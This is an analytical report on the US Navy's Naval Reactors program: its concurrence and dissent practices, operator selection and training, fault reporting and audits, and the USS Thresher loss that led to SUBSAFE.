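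The head of the safety section is one of the 25 section heads. He manages no reactor system, so he is under less pressure than most of his colleagues to relax a requirement to save money. An engineer who sees that a proposed letter has a safety aspect must include the safety section, for concurrence or for information. One weakness is that the letter's author makes that judgment first. If he misses the safety aspect, another reader has to notice it. Each laboratory has independent safety committees, which can comment on a proposal but cannot block it. The general manager settles any disagreement.

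Besides the risk that engineers would leave safety to the specialists, NASA warned that each additional person with an independent veto appears to reduce a project manager's authority and accountability. But without a veto, a safety chief who fails to persuade the director cannot stop a decision, even if he is right. Under SUBSAFE, no program manager can overrule a safety objection this way.

NASA rated reviewers' independence from 0 to 5. It gave a 1 to the managers at whichever laboratory is not leading a design, a 2 to the head of the safety section, a 3 to SUBSAFE's audit office and a 4 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. More independence is not always better, because reviewers further from the work often know less about its current details.

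The comparison also found that NR's organization was more like the space shuttle program's than like SUBSAFE's. Both NR and the shuttle program settled technical disputes largely within one line of authority. Columbia had broken up less than six months earlier, so this structure does not guarantee safety. If NR makes better decisions, much of the reason must be how people behave within the structure.

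### Keeping agreement from becoming automatic

A dozen people can concur in a letter without any of them reading it carefully, if each assumes that the others have. Rickover's rule of individual responsibility helps because the letter's author remains accountable for it however many people concur.

NR also expects its managers to examine a proposal critically when nobody objects to it. Bowman said that his staff ask hard questions about every issue, even one that seems minor. In slightly different words, they are:

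- What are the facts, and how do you know?
- Who is responsible?
- Who else knows about the problem, and what are those people doing?
- Which other ships or places might have it?
- What is the plan, and when will the work be finished?
- Have we designed, tested and operated anything like this before?
- What do we expect to happen?
- What is the worst that could happen?
- Who disagrees, and why?

The last question makes it harder for a manager to present a proposal as unanimous when it is not. Rickover sometimes argued the opposite side himself and pressed his staff until he knew whether they understood their own recommendation. But Duncan also reports that Rickover sometimes only glanced at a paper to see whether senior people he trusted had concurred. In those cases he relied on their agreement instead of reviewing the paper himself.

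Staff were also under pressure to answer quickly. Every morning Rickover received a list summarizing unanswered letters and naming the people responsible for answering them, and a section head with a large backlog could expect to be summoned. This kept problems from being neglected, but it probably also discouraged long technical arguments.

Concurrence works best when there is a definite proposal to dispute, so the system could miss a problem that nobody had written up as one. Duncan describes a case in which a series of minor problems had occurred. Everyone knew about some of them, but neither the representatives on site nor the engineers in Washington had put them together. An investigation found that the situation had become serious because the manager was having trouble handling the work.

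It is harder to establish how often anyone disputes a proposal. Bowman told Congress that nobody had to fear reprisal for disagreeing and that he gave a minority opinion the same weight as the consensus. He was describing his own management, and a junior engineer might have described it differently.

NASA's report is more detailed but not fully independent. Its team met with NR on five days between October 2002 and June 2003, for about 25 scheduled hours, including a three-hour training seminar. The head of NR's safety section signed the report and helped develop its chapter on NR. The report gives no count of dissents or holds and does not follow a real dispute from beginning to end. It is good evidence of what the procedure requires, but it does not show how often a lone objector wins.

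Duncan writes in his official history that meetings with Rickover could be long and stormy, and that people some way down the corridor could hear the arguments. Some staff left exhausted and bitter, though he says even they thought the results were outstanding. He does not name them or say whether any left over a technical disagreement.

In the foreword to Duncan's history, an officer writes more bluntly that Rickover professed to enjoy professional discussion, but "there was only one ultimate authority," and people who were slow to learn this were likely to lose their jobs. This makes Bowman's assurance hard to apply to the program's first three decades, although it does not prove that engineers kept quiet about reactor faults, and shouting can go together with real argument. Even under a gentler director, a young engineer who writes a dissent is disagreeing with colleagues in front of the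 person who hired her and who may decide whether she stays.

### When the director is wrong

If the director makes a bad technical decision, the section heads cannot outvote him. A laboratory or shipyard that receives the resulting letter can object in writing, but the director also settles that dispute. Anyone who wanted to overrule him would have to go outside NR, where few people would know enough about the technical question.

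Much therefore depends on whether the director can change his mind. In his 1979 article, Rickover told managers to face the facts even at great cost, and said that the man in charge must if necessary "kill his own child." He admitted this was not easy for anyone who had put years into a project.

Rickover changed his mind about the breeder, for example. In September 1963 he rejected a proposal from the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee to demonstrate breeding at Shippingport. He was then working on a large reactor core for a power station in California. Over the next two years the laboratories found that several of their estimates for that core were wrong. The fuel grew more than expected and pressed hard against its metal cladding, which was weaker than they had thought. Meanwhile, the data on breeding improved.

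Rickover gave the Commission, the agency above NR, three options, including continuing with the California core. In December 1965 the Commission chose the breeder demonstration at Shippingport. The program changed course because of measurements. Duncan does not mention any engineer whose dissent persuaded Rickover.

Outsiders also had an unusual chance to challenge Rickover at Shippingport. The government owned the reactor, so it did not need a license, but Rickover followed commercial licensing procedures because he wanted industry to use the technology. In December 1976 Pennsylvania officials complained that federal reviewers had concentrated on the new core and paid too little attention to the rest of the old plant. Rickover answered them at length the following March. They were not fully satisfied and took their questions to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee,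 both of which supported him. On August 12, 1977, two weeks before the reactor started, the state said it had no further comments.

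## How engineers and operators are selected, trained and re-examined

Concurrence and written dissent only work if the people reading a proposal know enough to spot a mistake in it. NR therefore puts great effort into choosing and training its headquarters engineers and the officers and enlisted sailors who run the reactors at sea. The director personally selects the engineers and officers.

### The interviews

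Candidates for an engineering job at headquarters must have taken certain technical courses and earned good grades. Three senior staff members interview each candidate, and then the director does. An officer who wants to operate reactors in the fleet interviews with at least two senior engineers and then the director, according to NASA.

Under Rickover, three experienced staff members first interviewed each officer and judged whether he could complete the training and then be trusted with a reactor. They had no formally prescribed criteria or methods, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*. Rickover's own interview, which followed, could be short. In Atomic Insights' *Amy Chua Would Make a Terrific Nuclear Power School Instructor*, a former submarine engineer officer recalls that Rickover asked why he was an English major, and then whether he had read any of Rickover's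 three books. He was accepted even though he had not read any of them.

Officially, the interviews covered things that college records leave out, such as a candidate's study habits and willingness to take on a difficult course (Denton 1979, *Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs*). Denton headed reactor regulation at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members asked for the comparison a month after Three Mile Island. He took his description of the Navy's program from Rickover's testimony to Congress, so it is detailed but not independent.

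A good judge of people may learn more from an unscripted interview than from a test score. But NR never sees how the candidates it rejects would have done in the program, so it cannot easily tell whether its interviewers are good judges.

### The path at headquarters

New engineers commit themselves to five years, most of them starting as naval officers. In 2003 Bowman described their introduction to the work:

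1. They take an introductory course at headquarters for the first several months.
2. They spend two weeks at a training reactor, where they see how the plant works and how sailors learn to run it.
3. They study nuclear engineering at graduate level for six months at the Bettis laboratory's Reactor Engineering School.
4. They spend three weeks at a shipyard, watching production and how the yard controls it.
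5. They return to headquarters to start a technical job, and for the next six months also attend seminars led by the most experienced staff.

Two weeks is too short to learn to operate a reactor. Bowman wanted the engineers to see that their work affected sailors' lives, and he stressed that the plant was real, "not a simulation or a PowerPoint presentation."

After five years, NR assesses each engineer and offers the best ones a permanent place as naval officers or civil servants. Engineers who stay for a whole career have therefore been selected twice, the second time by people who have worked with them. They also keep studying through courses that headquarters typically runs every month and opens to the whole staff.

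### The path to sea

Enlisted applicants need a high school diploma and good academic scores, while officers must be college graduates with technical training. Enlisted sailors begin at Nuclear Field "A" School in Charleston, South Carolina, where they study mathematics and practice on equipment (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). This takes 12 to 18 weeks, depending on whether they will be electricians, mechanics or reactor operators, according to a briefing by Joint Base Charleston.

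Officers and enlisted sailors then spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School. The enlisted course is at first-year college level and includes thermodynamics, reactor principles and radiation. Officers take a graduate-level version with additional subjects such as electrical engineering. A new class of about 400 starts every eight weeks.

In 1979 the course consisted of about 700 classroom hours, with weekly quizzes, a two-hour examination about every ten days and a four-hour examination at the end. Before teaching, instructors had to pass oral boards and give a trial lecture to the school's commanding officer, and afterwards they took a written test every year. The commanding officer, his deputy and the department heads each had to sit in on one instructor's class every week.

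Students then spend 24 weeks taking classes and standing supervised watches on a working reactor. Some train in New York State on a prototype, which is a land-based naval reactor. Others train on two retired submarines permanently moored in Charleston. One of these is USS La Jolla, the boat that went out of control during Rickover's 1981 sea trial.

Denton explains how students learned on the prototypes. A student first talked through an operation, such as starting a piece of equipment, and then did it while an instructor watched each step and corrected mistakes. The reactor stayed at constant power for the first watches, and startups, shutdowns and simulated emergencies came later. The instructor graded each watch, and an unsatisfactory one did not count toward qualification. Finally, students had to pass another four-hour written examination, a test watch and an interview with a three-man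 board, which had one member each from NR's field office, the plant's management and the officer instructors.

The full training now takes about 12 months for officers and 20 for enlisted sailors. The Charleston reactor unit trains about 3,000 operators a year with 1,400 Navy staff and 400 civilians from NR's laboratories. If each student stays six months, about 1,500 would be there at any time, so the staff would outnumber the students. The New York site appears to be much smaller. DVIDS's *Nuclear Power Training Unit Ballston Spa Conducts Change of Command* reports that one commander oversaw three classes and just over 200 new operators.

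Since 1952 the program has trained more than 158,000 people as operators. These public totals count successes, so nobody can work out a failure rate from them. For example, the Charleston schools produce about 2,600 graduates a year, while the reactor unit, which comes later in the training path, has 3,000 operators. The reactor unit also trains civilians, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many people fail.

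The Navy also plans to spend $338 million on full-scale simulators in Charleston and to train the first students on them in the mid-2030s. Simulators would let students practice responding to failures that nobody would risk causing on a working reactor. They would be a poor substitute for much of the time on real plants, because a student in a simulator knows that a mistake will do no damage.

### Following a procedure without following it blindly

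Rickover wanted operators to understand why they did something as well as what to do. The Navy still describes this as the principle behind the training, most recently in *CNO, MCPON Visit Nuclear Power Training Unit Charleston* (2026). For example, a procedure might require a cooling pump to keep running after a scram. An operator who has only memorized the step may not see why it matters. One who knows that radioactive decay keeps heating the core will understand what could happen if the pump stops, and may notice when another instruction would stop it by mistake.

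Bowman described the result as "verbatim-but not blind" compliance. Operators follow the written procedure exactly, but if it does not match conditions on the ship, they must stop and have the work replanned rather than improvise. According to Burnham's *Learning from a zero-incident industry*, nobody may depart from a written procedure without formal approval from the chain of command.

Operators repeat spoken orders word for word before acting on them, so that the officer can correct anything they misheard. An operator told to shut a particular valve, for example, repeats the order before touching anything. This doesn't help if the officer named the wrong valve.

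The Navy relies on what it calls forceful backup, meaning anyone who sees an error should speak up, regardless of rank. Burnham, a retired nuclear-trained commander, says officers never give orders in hushed tones, so people nearby can hear and intervene. He also wants everyone on watch to keep asking what is most likely to go wrong, what the first signs would be and what they would do. He recommended these habits to the oil industry while working for a consultancy, so he had a commercial reason to praise them.

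### Examinations that never end

Newly qualified operators must qualify again when they reach a ship and at every new assignment after that. Officers must later pass a comprehensive engineering examination run by Naval Reactors headquarters. Before taking command of a nuclear ship, they must complete a course there on operating reactor plants.

Most ships give all their nuclear operators a written examination at least once a month. Every two years each operator must requalify by passing a written examination and sometimes an oral one. The captain, the second-in-command and the engineer officer are exempt, but they oversee the training and teach many of the sessions.

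Operators also lose their qualification if they do not use it. In 1979 the officer in charge of the reactor plant during a watch had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month. If he did not, he was removed from the list of qualified people until he completed extra training chosen by the ship's engineer officer.

The Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board examines the whole ship once a year. The board has four to seven members, including one or two senior officers who have commanded ships. Over two or three days, it gives written examinations to the entire engineering department, reviews the department's records, interviews selected people and watches the crew deal with simulated emergencies. The board then tells the captain what it found, emphasizing weaknesses, and reports to the ship's superiors and to NR.

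The consequences of falling below the standard are clear for an individual but less clear for a ship. NASA describes the report and the captain's briefing but does not specify a penalty. A captain still has good reason to worry about a bad result, because the people who decide his next assignment will hear of it.

The examining board is independent of the crew, but it applies standards set by the director of Naval Reactors. If those standards leave out something important, every ship can pass and still have the same weakness. Civilian utilities chose and trained their own operators, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested and licensed them. No comparable outside agency licenses the Navy's operators.

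In other respects the Navy's system was more demanding in 1979. Every enlisted operator on a nuclear ship had to qualify, while a civil plant needed licenses only for its control-room operators and their supervisors. Unlike the Commission's inspectors, the Navy's examiners also watched crews carry out drills on a real plant.

### Learning from other people's accidents

NR had never had a reactor accident, so in 2003 its training drew on accidents elsewhere. One was at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho that exploded in 1961 after a control rod came out too far, killing the three men on duty. Another was Chernobyl, where in 1986 the crew ran a test with safety systems switched off.

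At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were already active when the accident began, and another 100 then went off. Operators who are used to ignoring alarms can easily miss the one that matters. Naval Reactors strictly limits alarms on its reactors to those that need a response, and the crew must tell the captain about any unexpected alarm they cannot clear.

NR's best-documented training session is about an accident outside nuclear power. Since 1996 the Knolls laboratory has run a three-hour seminar on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in one of its booster rockets. By May 2003 Knolls had given the seminar 143 times to more than 5,000 people. Instructors explain how the seal failed and what led up to the launch, and then everyone discusses the lessons.

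The seminar draws on *The Challenger Launch Decision*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because none has yet caused a disaster. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule, so telling people to obey the rules is not enough to prevent it. The instructors emphasize that managers must seek out minority opinions instead of waiting for somebody to object.

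Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session of Naval Reactors' (NR) training on the Challenger accident on May 15, 2003, three and a half months after the loss of Columbia. The attendance figures show that NR took the subject seriously, but not whether people behaved differently afterwards.

### What it costs the people in it

Students at the Charleston reactor unit work about 1,500 hours in six months, or nearly 60 hours a week, including rotating shifts. The reactors there run day and night all year. Tired people learn less and make more mistakes, so a workload meant to produce careful operators could partly defeat its purpose. Naval Reactors justifies demanding training in general by saying that it prevents problems and helps crews respond quickly in an emergency.

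The Charleston schools have mental health staff on site, a wellness center and, at "A" School, one adviser for every 25 students. The Navy evidently expects some students to need help, but these services do not show how many become ill or whether the training is to blame. Finding out would require comparing the students with sailors of the same age in other jobs.

NR also has to persuade people to join and stay. It offers entry bonuses, special pay and fast promotion, and colleges may award up to 77 credit hours for the training and experience. The qualifications make it easier to leave, because civilian employers want those skills. As with mental health, this evidence suggests a problem but doesn't show how large it is.

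Written examinations can also be a temptation to cheat, and some nuclear-trained sailors have done so.

Another objection is that the system selects for conformity. The interviewers succeeded in the program themselves and may prefer candidates who resemble them. Recruits then take the same courses and spend years passing examinations to standards set by one director. A sailor who has learned to repeat every order exactly may find it hard to correct a captain.

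NR replies that it teaches people to challenge their superiors, and Bowman told Congress that he insisted on forceful backup at every rank. The Challenger seminar supports him, since an organization that wanted only obedience would be unlikely to give thousands of people a three-hour course on looking for dissent. But this is still mostly NR's description of itself, and NASA's reassuring briefings about its own safety culture "did not reflect reality," according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003).

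## How small faults are reported and corrected

NR's claim to take small faults seriously is easier to check than its claims about dissent, because crews have to write the faults down and outsiders have read some of the records. Bowman told Congress that an important part of the technical effort was "working on small problems to prevent bigger problems from occurring." The main tool is the event report, a written account of a departure from normal operation, its causes, and the corrective action.

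### What goes into an event report

Crews must report departures from normal operating conditions, including any time equipment or a person does not perform as expected. A pump that runs hot would count, and so would an operator who opens the wrong valve. According to NASA, even an administrative or training problem can lead to a report.

The people who run the ship or site where the event happened write the report. They describe the event in detail and say what they will do to prevent another one. Engineers at headquarters review it, especially the proposed correction, and the director gets a copy. Other organizations in the program also receive it, so if a pump failed, for example, a crew with the same kind of pump can inspect theirs before it fails too.

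In the single-owner argument, this sharing is one of NR's advantages, but warnings can also pass between owners. Between January 1988 and August 1990, the Bettis laboratory checked 360 Nuclear Regulatory Commission documents on commercial parts and found 30 that were relevant to its own reactors.

Each report sorts causes into four categories: procedures, material, personnel and design. The writers then look for a more specific cause, such as excessive wear in a material failure. NR expects that an event may have more than one cause, because its plants have several layers of protection and a single failure seldom gets through them all. The correction has to address the contributing causes as well as the main one.

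NR calls the fact-finding meeting held soon after an event a critique. Those attending also decide on short-term corrections. If senior managers hold another meeting about long-term corrections, they must decide how someone will later check that these worked. Without that check, headquarters would know that a crew had rewritten a procedure, but not whether anyone now did the job differently.

When an event is too minor for a formal report to headquarters, the crew must still hold a critique and correct the fault. The Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board and NR's auditors later read these critiques. Before a major audit, a site has to write an honest assessment of its own weaknesses. The auditors criticize the site if they find a problem its managers missed, which gives the managers a reason to look for problems themselves.

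### Incidents, near misses and deficiencies

NR pictures its problems as a triangle. Deficiencies, the least serious and most numerous, form the base. Near misses are in the middle and incidents are at the top. The tip stands for the worst outcome, a reactor accident or, in radiation work, an overexposure.

After an incident, the ship's commanding officer or the head of the facility must report it in writing directly to the director. Management typically conducts a formal review of a near miss, and headquarters takes part in some of these reviews. People on the ship or site normally handle deficiencies themselves, though the director can step in if one interests him.

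NASA does not say where NR draws the lines between levels, or exactly how the triangle relates to the event reports. Headquarters has received event reports about blown fuses, which almost certainly don't belong at the top, so a fault can be low on the triangle and still produce a report.

### The picocurie lesson

Officers about to take command of a nuclear ship hear two instructors talk about radioactivity, the first in megacuries and the second in picocuries, a unit 10<sup>18</sup> times smaller. A curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second. A megacurie is a million curies, a suitable unit for the contents of a reactor core. A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, or about one decay every 27 seconds.

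The lesson is that people who worry about picocuries will not have to deal with megacuries, because the same working habits guard against both. The gloves, plastic bags and radiation surveys that contain a radioactive speck also help contain a spill, so a speck in the wrong place means that one of these precautions has failed. NR therefore treats radioactive contamination of anyone's skin as a significant event. In 2003 NASA wrote that there had been very few such cases in the nuclear fleet in five years, far fewer than in some civilian reactor programs.

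The General Accounting Office's auditors saw the same strictness at Bettis. GAO (1991) describes a contaminated spot, smaller than a dime, on the floor of a building there. The spot was within federal standards, but Bettis allowed no reading above natural background, and the laboratory removed it immediately. Bettis had already decontaminated the building once, so that cleanup had been incomplete despite the strict limit.

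NR's discharges into the sea are also very small. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, said that all the nuclear ships and their bases and shipyards had together released less than 0.002 curie of gamma radioactivity, excluding tritium, within 12 miles of shore in each of the previous eight years. A person who drank everything discharged into any one harbor in 1978 would have stayed within the annual limit for a radiation worker. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026) reports a total of less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity for all ports and harbors in 2025.

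Even 0.002 curie is two billion picocuries, so the lesson is about attitude rather than a literal limit. The figures are good evidence that NR controls routine releases, but much weaker evidence that this control is why it has never had a large release.

### What the auditors found in 1991

A House subcommittee chairman asked GAO to investigate allegations, mainly about the Knolls laboratory, of radiation overexposure, unsafe reactor design, asbestos and improper waste disposal. As part of the review, the auditors read event reports from NR's nine prototype reactors. GAO calls all of these "incident reports", regardless of how serious the event was.

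The prototypes had produced over 12,000 reports by July 1990, and the auditors read more than 1,700 of them. They read every report since the start of 1988, every report since 1983 that NR had rated slightly more significant than the rest, and every report about specific safety systems or possible environmental risks. They mostly found blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes by trainees, even though this selection should have made serious events easier to find. They concluded that no prototype had ever had an accident that damaged its fuel.

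Some reports had little to do with reactors. One, which NR had classified, described a mild electric shock an employee got from a vending machine.

GAO puts the prototypes' total operating time at 247 reactor-years, which works out to about 49 reports per reactor-year, or nearly one a week. Ships may well have a different rate, because the prototypes train beginners and seldom run at full power. But if the crews of all 103 naval reactors in 2003 had filed reports as often, headquarters would have received about 5,000 a year, or 20 every working day. No director could study that many closely, so he would depend on his engineers to notice a pattern. In the case Duncan describes, nobody had connected a series of minor problems.

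Much of NASA's favorable description of the reporting system repeats GAO's 1991 report almost word for word, so it does not independently confirm GAO's description. The repeated text includes the judgment, which GAO attributes to NR's director, that critical self-evaluation is a major strength of the program.

### From a pulled fuse to a closed report

In one of the cases that GAO considered typical, a student at a prototype had to clean and inspect some fuses and removed the wrong ones. The power failed for a moment and the reactor scrammed. There were no safety consequences, and more training followed. GAO gives no further details, so the steps below combine NR's general procedure with some invented ones:

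1. The operators on watch make sure that the plant is in a safe condition and record which fuses are missing.
2. A supervisor quickly gathers the student, the instructor and the rest of the watch. They establish that the student opened the wrong one of two neighboring panels.
3. They look for causes in all four categories. The student did not read the label (personnel), the instructions did not require a second person to confirm the panel (procedures), and the two panels look alike (design). Nothing broke, so there is no material cause.
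4. Managers decide where the event belongs on the triangle. Trainees are expected to cause some scrams, so it might count as a deficiency or a near miss. On a submerged submarine, the same mistake would cost the crew their main propulsion and could well be an incident, in which case the captain would have to write to the director.
5. The site sends in its report and proposes to retrain the student, require a second person and put larger labels on the panels. An engineer at headquarters asks whether labels are enough. Any change to the panels themselves would need concurrence.
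6. Other sites with the same panels receive the report and check their own labels and instructions.
7. The report stays open until the site has made the changes. Some months later, an auditor watches students inspect fuses. If they still reach for the wrong panel, the correction has failed and the site needs a better one.

In three of the four typical cases GAO summarizes, the only response it mentions is more training for the person who made the mistake. Training is quick and cheap, but it doesn't change the equipment the next student will use. GAO's short summaries may omit other corrections, but if the summaries are complete, NR sometimes settled for the easiest remedy.

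### Do small faults predict large ones?

NASA traces the triangle to H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance man whose book *Industrial Accident Prevention* first appeared in 1931. Heinrich estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers came to treat this ratio as a law and inferred that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths proportionally.

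Critics, notably the safety engineer Fred Manuele, point out that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original records are lost. One ratio also seems unlikely to fit every kind of work, since a roofer who slips is much more likely to die than a clerk who does. The ratio, applied literally, would predict about 36 major accidents from the prototypes' 12,000 reports (12,000 divided by 330), but there were none. The comparison is a little unfair because Heinrich was counting injuries, not pulled fuses, but it shows that his ratio can't be used to forecast reactor accidents.

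A more serious objection is that small and large accidents can have different causes. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, managers had taken a declining personal injury rate as a sign that the plant was safe. Preventing cuts and falls did not reduce the risk of overfilling a tower, which is what caused the explosion.

NR is less exposed to this objection because most of its reports concern the reactor plant and the people running it. The case for its system also requires only that a disaster usually takes several failures at once and that many of them happen separately beforehand, which is a more modest claim than Heinrich's ratio. *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety* (McKnight, 2019) describes a lecture in which Sullivan made this argument about near misses. He said that engineers who fix only the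 fault that nearly killed everyone may leave "the other four or five things" in the chain.

Suppose an accident requires four independent faults, each present a tenth of the time. All four will coincide one time in 10,000. If the crew halves how often one of them is present, the chance falls to one in 20,000, and halving all four lowers it to one in 160,000. This is a strong argument for examining the whole chain of faults, provided they are independent. Exhausted operators or a mistaken specification could cause all four at once, which would make the true risk far higher.

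Reports also can't reveal a design error that has no effect until the day of the accident. For those errors, NR depends on design reviews, testing and large safety margins. A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Engineers had recorded damage to the space shuttle's booster seals on several flights before a seal failure destroyed Challenger, but NASA launched it anyway.

### Candor and blame

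The person who makes a mistake is often the first to know about it and may be the only one. In another of GAO's cases, a worker entered the reactor space without a required pocket dosimeter, a small device that lets the wearer check his own radiation exposure. He was wearing his main dosimeter, which showed no exposure, but the breach still led to a report. If he had noticed the mistake himself, with nobody watching, he could have kept quiet.

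A purely self-interested worker will report a mistake if doing so hurts him less than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of being caught. If reporting means a week of retraining, and being caught in a cover-up would be 20 times as bad, he does better to keep quiet whenever the chance of being caught is below 5 percent. Managers can change his mind by watching more closely, punishing concealment more severely or making the consequences of reporting milder.

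At the time of GAO's review, NR field staff observed two of Knolls's prototypes for three hours every week, sometimes unannounced, and monitored them for 36 hours straight once a quarter. The no-blame critique is meant to make mistakes easier to admit. But a sailor whose mistake is recorded under "personnel" and who has to retrain may not feel the difference between being held responsible and being blamed, and some crews have falsified reactor logs.

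American aviation separates reporting from punishment more clearly than NR does. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, generally waives penalties for those who report promptly. NR has nothing quite like this, since one office sets the rules, receives the reports and influences careers. A single owner could create a separate channel but would have to give up some control over the information.

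Fear of blame also makes the number of reports hard to interpret. In a 1990s study of hospital nursing teams, Amy Edmondson found that better-led teams recorded higher rates of medication errors, apparently because their members were more willing to discuss them. A drop in NR's reports could therefore mean that crews made fewer mistakes or hid more of them. The prototypes' rate of nearly one report a week per reactor at least suggests that people there were not hiding everything.

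GAO also looked for problems that the reports had missed. It sent a memorandum to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting anyone who knew of a problem to contact GAO's Albany office in the evening or on a weekend. One employee told the auditors about an area he thought was contaminated enough to need warning signs. They surveyed it and found some contamination, but far below that level. The area had been more contaminated in the past, and Knolls had cleaned it up.

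The auditors followed up the allegations and found no basis for the claim that conditions were unsafe. This is better evidence of candor than NR's own assurances, but a sailor at sea, living with his superiors for months, would have found it harder to contact an auditor in private.

### Whether the reports prevented accidents

GAO judged the reports thorough but did not try to show that they had prevented an accident. That would be hard to prove, because when a correction works, no accident happens. The most useful evidence would be a record of how often the same fault recurred after ships received a report about it. NR presumably has the data to work this out, but many of its reports are classified.

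An asbestos case is the closest thing to a before-and-after test. For three months in 1986, Navy personnel removed asbestos at Knolls's Kesselring site in New York State, and the amount in the air exceeded federal exposure limits. A five-member NR board blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned, performed and controlled the work. Knolls then rebuilt its asbestos program, modeling it as far as possible on its radiological controls. Six months after the board's report, Knolls's own assessment found that the program met federal standards. GAO later took 57 air samples across NR's sites, and none contained a significant amount of asbestos.

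The asbestos episode modestly supports NR's approach, since conditions improved once Knolls gave asbestos the kind of attention it already gave radiation. But Knolls changed its training and work controls at the same time, so reporting can't be credited with all of the improvement. People at Kesselring had also been writing up blown fuses for years, and the asbestos work there still went wrong for three months, which shows that careful habits with one hazard don't automatically extend to another, even at the same site.

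Rickover did not think a reporting procedure would work by itself. He told Congress about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships were having serious engineering problems. The admiral asked him for a copy of one procedure that NR used to identify faulty equipment. The admiral thought it would solve his problem, Rickover said, "but it did not."

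## The loss of USS Thresher and the SUBSAFE certification system

The Navy created SUBSAFE, a set of written procedures, after a single accident, the loss of USS Thresher, and people still disagree about what caused the loss. The procedures seem to work in shipyards and offices that Rickover never ran, although he doubted that another command could get his results by copying one of his own procedures.

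### April 10, 1963

USS Thresher was the first submarine of its class, with a test depth of 1,300 feet (about 400 metres). According to a U.S. Navy history, it had been at or near that depth at least 40 times. In June 1962 the Navy tested how well the submarine withstood underwater explosions, then sent it to Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine for a long overhaul.

Thresher left for sea trials on April 9, 1963, with 112 Navy personnel and 17 civilians aboard. *USS Thresher* (Houston, 2020), written before Houston became NR's director, describes a shallow dive that day and another to half of test depth. The boat stayed submerged overnight and began its deep dive the next morning, with the rescue ship Skylark listening from the surface. According to NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), it descended in a slow circle, stopping every 100 feet so the crew could check its systems.

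At 9:13 Skylark's crew heard a garbled message that Thresher was "experiencing minor difficulty," had its bow up and was trying to blow its tanks. They asked whether the captain was in control and got no answer. The only clear words in the last message, at 9:17, were "test depth." The crew then heard a noise that one of them recognized from the Second World War as a ship breaking up. The wreck lies in 8,400 feet of water.

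A court of inquiry sat until June 5. Martin, a Navy captain who piloted the deep-diving craft Trieste in the search for the wreck, quotes its opinion on the probable cause, which comes to this:

1. Something in the engine room failed and left a hole between 2 and 5 inches across.
2. Seawater reached electrical equipment, and the reactor scrammed.
3. The crew's procedures did too little to limit the effects of the flooding and the lost power.
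4. The system for blowing the ballast tanks was too weak and probably froze.

At 1,300 feet, holes of those sizes would let in roughly 6 to 40 tonnes of water a minute, according to the standard formula for flow through an opening. The crew had no central control for shutting the valves that might have isolated the leak, and had to unbolt parts of the deck to reach some emergency equipment.

To test parts of its explanation, the court had a jet of water at test-depth pressure aimed at a piece of electronic equipment. The jet produced violent spray, fog and noise. An officer who watched recalls thinking that nobody at depth could have heard an order over the noise.

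The court also had the air system tested on a sister ship, USS Tinosa. Compressed air cools sharply as it expands, so moisture can freeze. Strainers in Tinosa's air pipes iced up and stopped the flow within 30 seconds. Nobody had tried a full blow from test depth on Thresher, and the Navy did not require crews to dry the air.

The court thought that even with a broken pipe, Thresher could have surfaced from almost any flood if its main turbines had kept running much longer. They stopped partly because of how NR ran its reactors. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the procedure after a scram was to shut off steam to the engine room, which stopped the main engines and the generators that supplied most of the electricity. This kept the engines from drawing too much heat out of the reactor plant, but it also took away the boat's best means of surfacing.

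Thresher's main steam valves were designed to close automatically after a scram, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017). The boat's most experienced reactor officer, Lieutenant Raymond McCoole, was ashore because his wife needed medical care. His assistant had just finished retraining that emphasized the rules for protecting the reactor. No one can know whether McCoole would have acted differently or had time to do so.

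### What 145 joints could tell the shipyard

The Navy's leading explanation for the loss is that a silver-brazed pipe joint failed. To make such a joint, a worker melts a silver alloy into the narrow gap between a pipe and its fitting. An inspector cannot tell from the outside how much of the gap the alloy has filled. Ultrasonic testing, which sends sound through the metal and measures the echoes, had only just come into use when Thresher entered the shipyard.

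Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. Sullivan told Congress that inspectors used the new test on 145 of them on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning only as many as they could test without delaying the ship. About 20 of the 145, or 14 percent, were substandard. The same rate across all 3,000 joints would give about 420 substandard joints, which is where the Navy's figure of "more than 400" comes from.

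A sample of 145 gives only a rough estimate of the total number of bad joints. If inspectors had picked the joints at random, the standard error would be √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 145), or about 2.9 percentage points. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 8 to 20 percent, or 240 to 600 bad joints.

But the sample wasn't random. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that the shipyard separately tested all the joints it took apart during the overhaul, and that the 145 came from those it had left alone. The 14 percent therefore applies at best to the undisturbed joints. If inspectors chose the joints that were easiest to reach, the others may have been worse, because a joint that is hard to reach was probably also hard to braze. If they started with joints they already suspected, the rest were better.

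Even the total number of joints depends on which ones are counted. The Naval Institute gives 3,326 joints at least two inches across in the air, seawater and hydraulic systems. Martin estimates 3,000 in the propulsion plant and another 5,000 in other critical systems.

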